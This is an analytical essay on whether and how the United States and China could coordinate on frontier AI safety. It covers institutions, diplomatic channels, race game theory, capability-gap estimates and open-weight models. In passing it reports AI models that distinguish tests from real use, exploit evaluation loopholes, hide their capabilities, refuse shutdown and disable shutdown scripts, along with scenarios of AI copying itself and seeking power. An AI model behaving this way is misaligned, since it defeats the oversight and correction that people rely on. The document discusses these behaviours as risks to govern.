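# Coordinating AI safety between the United States and China, and the risks of well-meant engagement

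## Who would have to coordinate, and on what?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, interpret images and do many other kinds of work. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Since the late 2010s a few researchers, and more recently both governments, have asked how much that work requires the two countries to deal with each other.

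The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the programming tasks AI agents could reliably finish had grown in a year from ones that take a human under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. An agreement about "frontier models" therefore covers different systems each year unless its drafters include a definition that changes with the technology. The vocabulary is changing too, and American officials now often call the technology "superintelligence", or SI, which *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives as the Trump administration's preferred term.

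### The dangers at issue

Misuse by third parties means that someone outside either government, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist group, uses a capable model to cause harm. Fraud committed with such models is already well documented, but cyberattacks and weapons are graver worries. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

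AI accidents can happen even when no user means harm. They range from unreliable behavior to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Developers look for warning signs before release, but Bengio and colleagues found that such testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

The remaining danger is conflict between states. One government might use AI against the other, or misread what the other's systems are doing. Bengio and colleagues do not give this its own category. They list "systemic" risks alongside malicious use and malfunctions, but these are risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, which a country can largely address at home. Conflict is hard to leave out when considering the United States and China. It also overlaps with misuse, since hackers associated with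 governments use AI tools too.

Some of these dangers would be easier to discuss than others. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the most workable place to start, since neither government wants third parties to gain such capabilities. Cyber operations are more sensitive because American officials accuse China of conducting them against US infrastructure, so each side would be discussing the other's weapons as well as a common threat.

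Race dynamics put pressure on rival developers to cut safety work so as not to fall behind. A company that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers or the strategic lead to a competitor that releases first. The competitor faces the same risk, so both test less than they would like. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, calls the result a "race to the bottom". The review also cites official language about coming first. An American commission wrote in 2021 that "whoever translates AI developments into applications first will have the advantage", and China's 2017 AI plan spoke of seizing the strategic initiative.

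Wanting to be first does not have to ruin safety, though. 80,000 Hours concedes that drug companies also gain by being early, and that regulation, legal liability and market forces can stop a race to the bottom. A developer that comes second can save money by learning from the first developer's research. The strength of the pressure to be first in AI depends on such rules and incentives, and the pressure exists between two companies in San Francisco as well as between two countries.

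### What counts as coordination

People use "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation" almost interchangeably. The definitions that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues adopt in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) separate them:

- **Coordination**: parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals, and then act independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without undertaking any joint effort to act on it.
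- **Collaboration**: parties pursue a shared goal by joint work, as when the US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran a joint research and testing exercise.
- **Cooperation**: the general word for both.

A signed statement counts as coordination in this sense, even if no signatory changes anything afterwards. Coordination also exposes fewer secrets than joint work, which brings each side's people close to the other's methods. Countries acting in parallel do not need to share a laboratory, code or data, so rivals may well coordinate even if they refuse to work jointly. For example, the American and Chinese presidents coordinated in November 2024 when they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Each country carries out that promise, or fails to, by itself.

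Engagement is a broader term for any deliberate contact between people in the United States and China about AI risk, from a translated paper to a summit. It includes everything that comes before an agreement.

### The American side

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the leading American developers. The Commerce Department enforces export controls, helps set technical standards and houses the government's main body for testing the developers' models. Originally the US AI Safety Institute, that body was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Asia Society, all four developers and Microsoft have voluntary arrangements for CAISSI to evaluate advanced models. It can make recommendations but cannot stop a release.

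The US center for AI safety is in a weak position for an organisation with such a central task. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). According to PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

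Several other departments hold a piece of the subject:

- The Treasury has a leading part in the talks with China, largely because they grew out of trade negotiations that its secretary, Scott Bessent, runs.
- The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability.
- The National Security Agency brings expertise in cyber operations, both offensive and defensive.
- The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, with the national laboratories, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

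Outside government, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Brookings Institution, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology study Chinese AI and advise policymakers. Stanford's DigiChina project translates and explains Chinese policy. These institutions are less closely tied to the state than their Chinese counterparts, though 80,000 Hours warns that think tanks working on national security may face pressure to serve policymakers' wish for strategic advantage.

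### The Chinese side

The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Many of their best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, devoted a September 2026 issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, to whether releasing models this way is safe.

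Authority over these companies lies with many bodies, which Asia Society maps as follows:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and algorithms, and companies must register generative AI services with it.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and infrastructure.
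- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research.
- The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks, and the Commerce Ministry manages China's export controls.
- The Ministries of Public Security and State Security deal with cybercrime and intelligence, and the People's Liberation Army with military uses.

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is subordinate to the industry ministry, runs safety assessments that Chinese companies can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also test models. According to AI Safety in China, the director of the Shanghai laboratory chairs the national standards committee's AI safety group, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT and from state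 cybersecurity and police institutes: the national computer emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and an information security evaluation centre.

China deals with foreign AI safety institutes through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing institutions, launched in February 2025, whose main function is to represent China abroad. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. An American official looking for a counterpart to CAISI would therefore find a coalition with an ambiguous relationship to the government, and would probably have to approach its members one by one.

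Tsinghua University is the centre of that network. Its best-known figures on the subject are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Peking University has a laboratory that studies alignment, or how to make AI systems act as people intend, and Fudan University has a centre for AI governance.

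Nearly all Chinese universities and think tanks have some tie to the state. Singer and colleagues add that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and that academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership. These ties can make a Chinese professor a better route into government than most American professors, but they also make it hard for an outsider to tell a personal opinion from an official position.

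The American and Chinese systems share what Asia Society calls an expertise-authority gap. In both, the people who know how to test a frontier model and the people who can give orders are mostly different people. A promise between the two presidents would still need someone on each side who can carry it out.

### Channels and barriers

Diplomats distinguish Track I talks, which are official talks between governments, from Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between scientists, scholars and former officials. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish a Track I dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published by AI Safety in China, expected the agreement to end a two-year freeze. The governments have since agreed on an incident channel, through which each would warn the other of a serious AI incident. Scott Singer of the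 Carnegie Endowment convenes Track II meetings between American and Chinese AI experts. Participants in such meetings cannot bind their governments, but they can build trust and test ideas that officials may later take up. The distinction between the tracks is less clear with Chinese institutions. For example, most members of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds dialogues with American think tanks, are retired government officials.

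Ordinary research contact is much more extensive than contact through either track. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author.

Export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring technology abroad, work in the opposite direction. The most relevant American controls restrict Chinese access to the advanced chips used to train frontier models and to the machines that make those chips. Bucknall and colleagues note that the explicit purpose of these controls is to protect an American advantage in AI. The controls are partial and subject to change. After the May 2026 summit, Fudan University researchers recorded both a bill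 in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and an announcement by Trump that certain chips could be sold to China. Trade restrictions also apply to named organisations, including Huawei, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions an American safety researcher might most want to work with. China proposed its own AI export controls in October 2026.

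According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, American negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion when they proposed the incident channel. Analysts disagree about whether the controls make safety talks easier or harder. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants narrow talks backed by maximum pressure on chips.

### Where the concern came from

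Career advisers made an early attempt to turn this worry into a field of work. Todd and Tse (2018) wrote *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. China had announced the summer before that it meant to lead the world in AI, and few people in the movement knew much about the country. In the guide, now online as 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, Todd and Tse made a modest request for at least ten people with three or more years of relevant study or life in China, perhaps four of them working on AI.

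The guide advised against a broad campaign to spread its ideas in China. It warned that a badly chosen first message would be hard to withdraw, and that the setback would be nearly irreversible if the authorities blacklisted an organisation. It favoured a few strong connections with Chinese experts. Some Chinese technical specialists were already worried about catastrophic AI risk, a concern that Singer and colleagues trace to at least the late 2010s.

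80,000 Hours is more guarded in the later career review, which covers only AI. It rates the path "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit, based on what it calls a shallow investigation. It estimates that roughly 100 people worldwide worked full time on China–Western coordination on AI safety and governance in 2021. It expects the typical person who joins them to have little impact, but recommends the work because a few might have a great deal.

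It also warns that the work can do harm. Someone acting alone on a mistaken judgement could set back the whole field, and a safety researcher who joins a Chinese AI company might mainly help it build more powerful systems faster. These are advisers' judgements, based on few measured outcomes, but they raise two questions. Does reducing the gravest risks from AI require the United States and China to coordinate, or could each do enough alone? And which attempts to bring them together make people safer?

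## Why would AI safety need both the United States and China?

Some harms from AI would spread beyond the country that caused them. If a terrorist group designed a pathogen with a model's help, the disease would reach both Americans and Chinese, whichever country had trained the model. McGuire expects little good faith from Beijing on AI safety, but still considers preventing this a shared interest of the two governments. Research accidents have probably crossed borders before. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which genetic sequencing suggests came from a laboratory.

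Protection against such harms is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. Countries tend to provide too little of such goods. A country that reduces the gravest AI risks bears the whole burden, including slower progress at home, but 80,000 Hours argues that even a large country captures only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose a country loses 10 in delayed products by adopting a testing rule that prevents 30 in expected harm worldwide. The country itself would have suffered 8 of that harm, its rival 8 and everyone else 14. If the country adopts the rule alone, it loses 10 and gains 8, leaving it worse off by 2. If its rival adopts the same rule with the same effects, each loses 10 and gains 16, leaving each better off by 6. But each would do better still if only the other adopted the rule, because it would gain 8 and lose nothing.

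This argument does not apply equally to all of AI safety. A developer whose model deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has a reason of its own to fix the fault. Underinvestment in safety is worst where the harm spreads widely and nobody can make the developer pay for it.

So far, a careful country does some good by itself, since its rule spares the world 30 whatever the rival does. But if its delay lets a less careful rival build the most powerful systems first, the world may get the same dangerous system anyway, and the careful country will have lost its lead. Countries have provided global public goods before, and 80,000 Hours gives the ozone layer as an example. But a country that gave up ozone-destroying chemicals did not risk falling behind in a technology that might decide its military position.

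### A game for two players

In this game, two players each choose whether to race or be careful, for instance by holding a model back until it passes safety tests. Each number measures how good an outcome is for the player choosing the row.

| | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player is careful. Care is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Care is therefore the better choice when 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3. A government that is 60% sure its rival will be careful would race, while one with the same goals that is 70% sure would be careful too.

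If the prize for racing against a careful player rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3*p* + 2. Being careful would then be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible. Each player races even when certain that the other will not, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

Game theorists call the first game a Stag Hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The second is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, reassurance can be enough, because if each side gives the other good reason to expect caution, both will want to be cautious. Reassurance does nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs or enforce a bargain. A penalty of 2 on anyone who races would work, because racing would then be worth 3*p* and caution 4*p*. But if inspectors catch only half the racers, the penalty is worth 1 on average and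 racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is never less than 4*p*. The success of such an agreement therefore depends on how well compliance can be checked.

The payoffs for Washington and Beijing depend on how much each government thinks it would gain by coming first and how dangerous it thinks a race would be, so nobody can look them up. A government that believes it is in the second game will race even if it is wrong, which is one reason to worry that talk of a race can start one.

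Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general version of this calculation. They were at OpenAI and wrote about companies, but the algebra is the same for states. They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the first game:

- **High trust:** each player is more confident that the other will be careful, so *p* rises.
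- **Shared upside:** mutual care is worth more, say 5 instead of 4.
- **Low exposure:** a careful player who meets a racer loses less, and gets 1 instead of 0.
- **Low advantage:** racing against a careful player brings less, say 2 instead of 3.
- **Shared downside:** a race looks worse for both, say 1 each instead of 2.

Any one of the last four changes lowers the confidence a player needs from 2/3 to 1/2. Convincing evidence that a race would be dangerous can therefore help even if the two sides remain as suspicious of each other as before.

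Repetition helps too. Take the harder game, with the prize of 5, and suppose that each round may be followed by another and that a careful player who meets a racer will race in every later round. Betrayal then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of another round is above one in three. Askell and colleagues note that threats of retaliation and promises of reciprocity can make a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma resemble a Stag Hunt. They also warn that if AI progress is very fast, the contest may be closer to a single round, with little time for either side to earn trust or punish a breach.

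Regulation and legal liability also restrain companies such as drug makers, but no regulator has authority over both the United States and China, and neither country could easily sue the other for a disaster.

### What the race models add

The two-player game offers only two choices and leaves out how close the rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which teams choose how much safety to give up. It has these variables:

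- *n*, the number of teams.
- *c*, a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e*, enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

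The simplest case is the one where no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so

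*s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*),

or zero once *µ* is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Knowledge makes this worse. The table gives the risk of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *µ* at 1.5 throughout.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
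|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from a runner-up close behind the leader. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* in capability and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. The runner-up finds this worthwhile unless *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead therefore cuts its safety to 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader who is a full point ahead can choose complete safety.

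Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, and lowers it more than keeping teams from knowing each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But they assume a single race that the team with the highest score is certain to win, whereas real research involves luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues restore the role of luck in a model of two states, where a lead in performance raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A lead of half a point gives the stronger state a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 10. States that learn about a rival's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger except in highly decisive races, so in most cases it is safer for both sides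 to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. This qualifies the earlier result a good deal. It also makes the advice for AI depend on how likely a small lead is to bring victory, which is very hard to estimate.

The atomic bomb is one case of ignorance doing harm. American scientists built it partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

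A third model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), concerns the country that is behind. States in this model can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Safety research can also partly undo its own benefit in this model, because a safer version of a risky technology is more tempting to deploy. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, whether this can prevent a race depends on how far behind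 the laggard is.

These results come from mathematical models, and no one has tested them on two governments building AI. The three models differ on whether openness and a close race are dangerous, but enmity never makes the race safer in any of them and often makes it more dangerous.

### Could one country secure safety alone?

The main objection to this argument is that a country far enough ahead would not need its rival's help. Without a treaty or inspectors, it could hold its own models back for months of testing, still be first, and publish its safety methods for others to copy. The race models partly support this, since a leader with a large enough advantage can take full precautions without losing the race, and a rival far behind has little reason to take risks. Whether the United States is in that position depends in part on the size of its lead.

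Most estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models lag take a model's test scores and find when a leading American or closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of ability. *Open-weight models*, from the American research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate for hacking skills, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro for the American government, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in June.

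| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
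| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| McGuire | May 2026 | China with the United States | 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI found a gap of eight. On a public mathematics test, the Chinese model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which left little room for a gap to show. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44% and 78%. A developer can tune a model to public tests, or let their questions slip into its training data, but it can't do either with questions it has never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests on the forum LessWrong, also found a longer lag on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public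 ones (four to six). CAISI may have a motive to favor American models, since it belongs to the department that enforces American export controls, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

The measured gap also depends on the date used. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score at the start of September. Kimi was 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access on October 23, 64 days behind when the weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind when Raschka did the calculation in December. The gap grows by a day every day until the next release. It also varies by skill, though cyber is not always where Chinese models are weakest. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American models in cyber than overall.

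Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same at present, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but they would differ if Chinese companies kept their best models closed. Laboratories may also have stronger models than any they have released, as Raschka points out, and public scores cannot show which country that favours.

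Three to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for the American lead in released models. The higher figures deserve more weight for DeepSeek V4 Pro because they come from harder and less familiar tests, but newer Chinese models have done better. The lead also limits how long the leader can pause and stay ahead. An American company with a three-month lead would lose it by spending three more months on testing than its Chinese rival.

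The lead does not belong to a single company, either. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded the scores on another general index in October. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from three American companies, were tied at 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. An American company that paused would therefore have lost ground to its American rivals as well as to Chinese ones. To use the national lead for safety, the American government would first have to slow all its companies together. It could do that by law, but it could not do the same to companies in China.

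The objection would be stronger if America's lead were bigger. McGuire thinks tighter chip controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, but he does not conclude that America could then manage alone. He wants to use the lead as leverage to bring China to an agreement, and writes that over the long term the risk from non-state groups with dangerous models will require cooperation.

AI safety needs both countries because the one that is behind eventually catches up. If an American company spends eight months making a model safe, a Chinese company may by then have an equally capable model without the same safeguards. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious cyber requests, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A long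 lead gives the leading country time to strengthen its defences and to offer safety methods, which the follower may well adopt because copying them takes little effort, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower will use them.

A leader could go further and use its advantage to stop the follower from ever building such systems. That would remove the need for agreement, but a follower that saw it coming would have every reason to treat defeat as intolerable. Stafford and colleagues expect a capable follower to gamble in that situation.

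So the objection is strongest for accidents with the most advanced system in the leader's own laboratories, because a country with a long lead could probably lower that risk a great deal by itself. The objection is much weaker for misuse or accidents involving the systems that others build a few months later.

### What open-weight release changes

Open-weight release makes it even harder for either country to manage AI safety alone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, watch for misuse and cut off users. People who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, no matter how well these resist clever prompts. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran them on rented computers, without needing to ask Z.ai for access. A criminal group with enough money could do the same.

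The lag between closed and open models then determines how long restrictions on a dangerous ability can work. If a closed American model is the first to have such an ability, its developer can restrict who uses it. Some months later an open model may have it too, and the restriction stops protecting anyone. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. A model can be well behind the best and still be able to do serious damage, which is what matters for safety here.

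Companies in both countries release the weights of capable AI models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, and Raschka put it about six months behind the closed frontier, compared with three months for China's Kimi. On his figures, if every Chinese company stopped releasing weights tomorrow, a given ability would become freely available roughly three months later than it otherwise would. That delay is worth having, but an agreement that bound only China would leave most of the problem in place. An agreement that bound only the United States would do even less, because the Chinese open models are ahead.

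### Do other countries have to take part?

Coordination between the United States and China may be enough for now to cover the most capable AI systems, since their companies build nearly all of them. 80,000 Hours says Europe and Britain matter to the extent that they have their own laboratories or influence over global regulation.

The race models suggest that a third serious developer would make things worse. In the calculation above, adding one more team at full enmity raises the risk of disaster from 25% to 50% when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues found that an extra team can lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and skill counts for much more than cutting corners, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. In most cases, though, they favour fewer teams, and they think merging groups would be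 the most useful way to reduce the number.

A third player also makes reassurance harder. In the first game, a player needed to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would be cautious. If caution is now worthwhile only when both of the others are cautious, a government that trusts each of them 80%, and thinks they decide independently, is only 64% sure that both will hold back. It therefore races, although it would have held back if it had faced either rival alone.

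The two governments could therefore start without the rest of the world, which would probably be easier. They would need other governments later if new developers reached the frontier, or if a company elsewhere released the weights of a model that the two had agreed to keep closed.

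## How seriously does each side take the dangers?

If a government will be careful only when its rival is too, it has to judge how seriously the rival takes the dangers. Speeches are weak evidence, since a government can warn of catastrophe to look responsible or to slow a competitor down. Rules are better evidence if somebody enforces them. The best evidence is a sacrifice that a government or company has made for safety, such as delaying a release or accepting a weaker product. In both countries, such sacrifices have been much rarer than statements about the dangers.

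### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese official documents have mentioned loss of control over AI for several years. In its 2021 ethical norms, the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control at all times, as Singer and colleagues record. In September 2024 TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework includes a scenario, summarised in the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in which future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

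Framework 2.0, which followed in September 2025, added the possibility that AI would make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before any of this happened. It also covers the misuse of AI to develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" is meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to an expert commentary on the regulator's website.

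TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete than the first two versions. It describes models that refused an instruction to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, and models that hid their capabilities once they detected a test. It also acknowledges that users of open models may remove or weaken the safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy. This is an awkward admission because Chinese companies release many open models. But the frameworks are guidance rather than law, and the third calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

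The sternest warning appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide published under the name Qing Yuan, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI gets better very fast, perhaps by improving itself. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

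*Qiushi* is where the Party explains its thinking to its own officials, so the passage is hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. But it is only one sentence in a long essay, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), an extract on remedies, proposes red lines but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

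In an interview with People's Daily (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said he would rather slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than rush humanity into a danger it can't come back from. So a Party newspaper will at least print the argument for slowing down. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, a *Qiushi* article on the frontier and the competition in AI, the head of CAICT, a state testing body, repeated Xi Jinping's instruction that faster AI development is a strategic question for China (Yu, 2026).

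### Chinese rules, and what they protect

China's binding rules deal mostly with issues other than these dangers. Its July 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess the safety of their services, but Singer and colleagues found that these assessments focus mainly on keeping out politically sensitive content. The final text was milder than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety, at a time when the leadership wanted growth after the pandemic lockdowns.

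Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argues that Western researchers see agreement on safety where there is little. His main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 and which took effect that November. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against 31 risks. Some of these risks would be familiar abroad, but violations of "core socialist values" come first. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions, which treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

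Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek named none and said that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and also praised the government's work. One question put to three models is a small test, but the answers match the standards. Since Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, a Chinese company's promise of "AI safety" may refer to censorship, dangerous abilities or both.

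This is good evidence of which risks come first in the rules that companies must obey. It is weaker evidence of what officials privately fear, because a government can censor chatbots and also worry about losing control of them. The censorship rules also require a company to file its model with the Cyberspace Administration, and meet the standards, before it can legally launch the model in China. The United States has no equivalent procedure. If Chinese officials decided to require tests for help with biological weapons, they could add them to the existing process.

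Chinese regulators have moved a little in that direction. In May 2026, the country's cyberspace regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The duty to get better is hard to enforce unless someone sets a minimum standard.

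China has yet to pass a general AI law. In July 2024 the Party leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. More than two years later, on 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to speed up legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

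### A safety institute without a budget

CnAISDA, the network that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes, exists because a small group of experts wanted a Chinese institute. Britain and the United States had announced theirs in late 2023. Singer and colleagues use interviews and Chinese documents to trace what happened next. Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 grew more open to creating a counterpart, and the Party leadership issued its statement on safety supervision in July. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up rival institutions, and several websites claimed to belong to the Chinese institute. Because the institute became a network, the government did not have to choose one of the rival groups.

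Its launch document is bolder than most official Chinese texts of the time. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The French and Indian institutes, announced a few weeks earlier, had not raised the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

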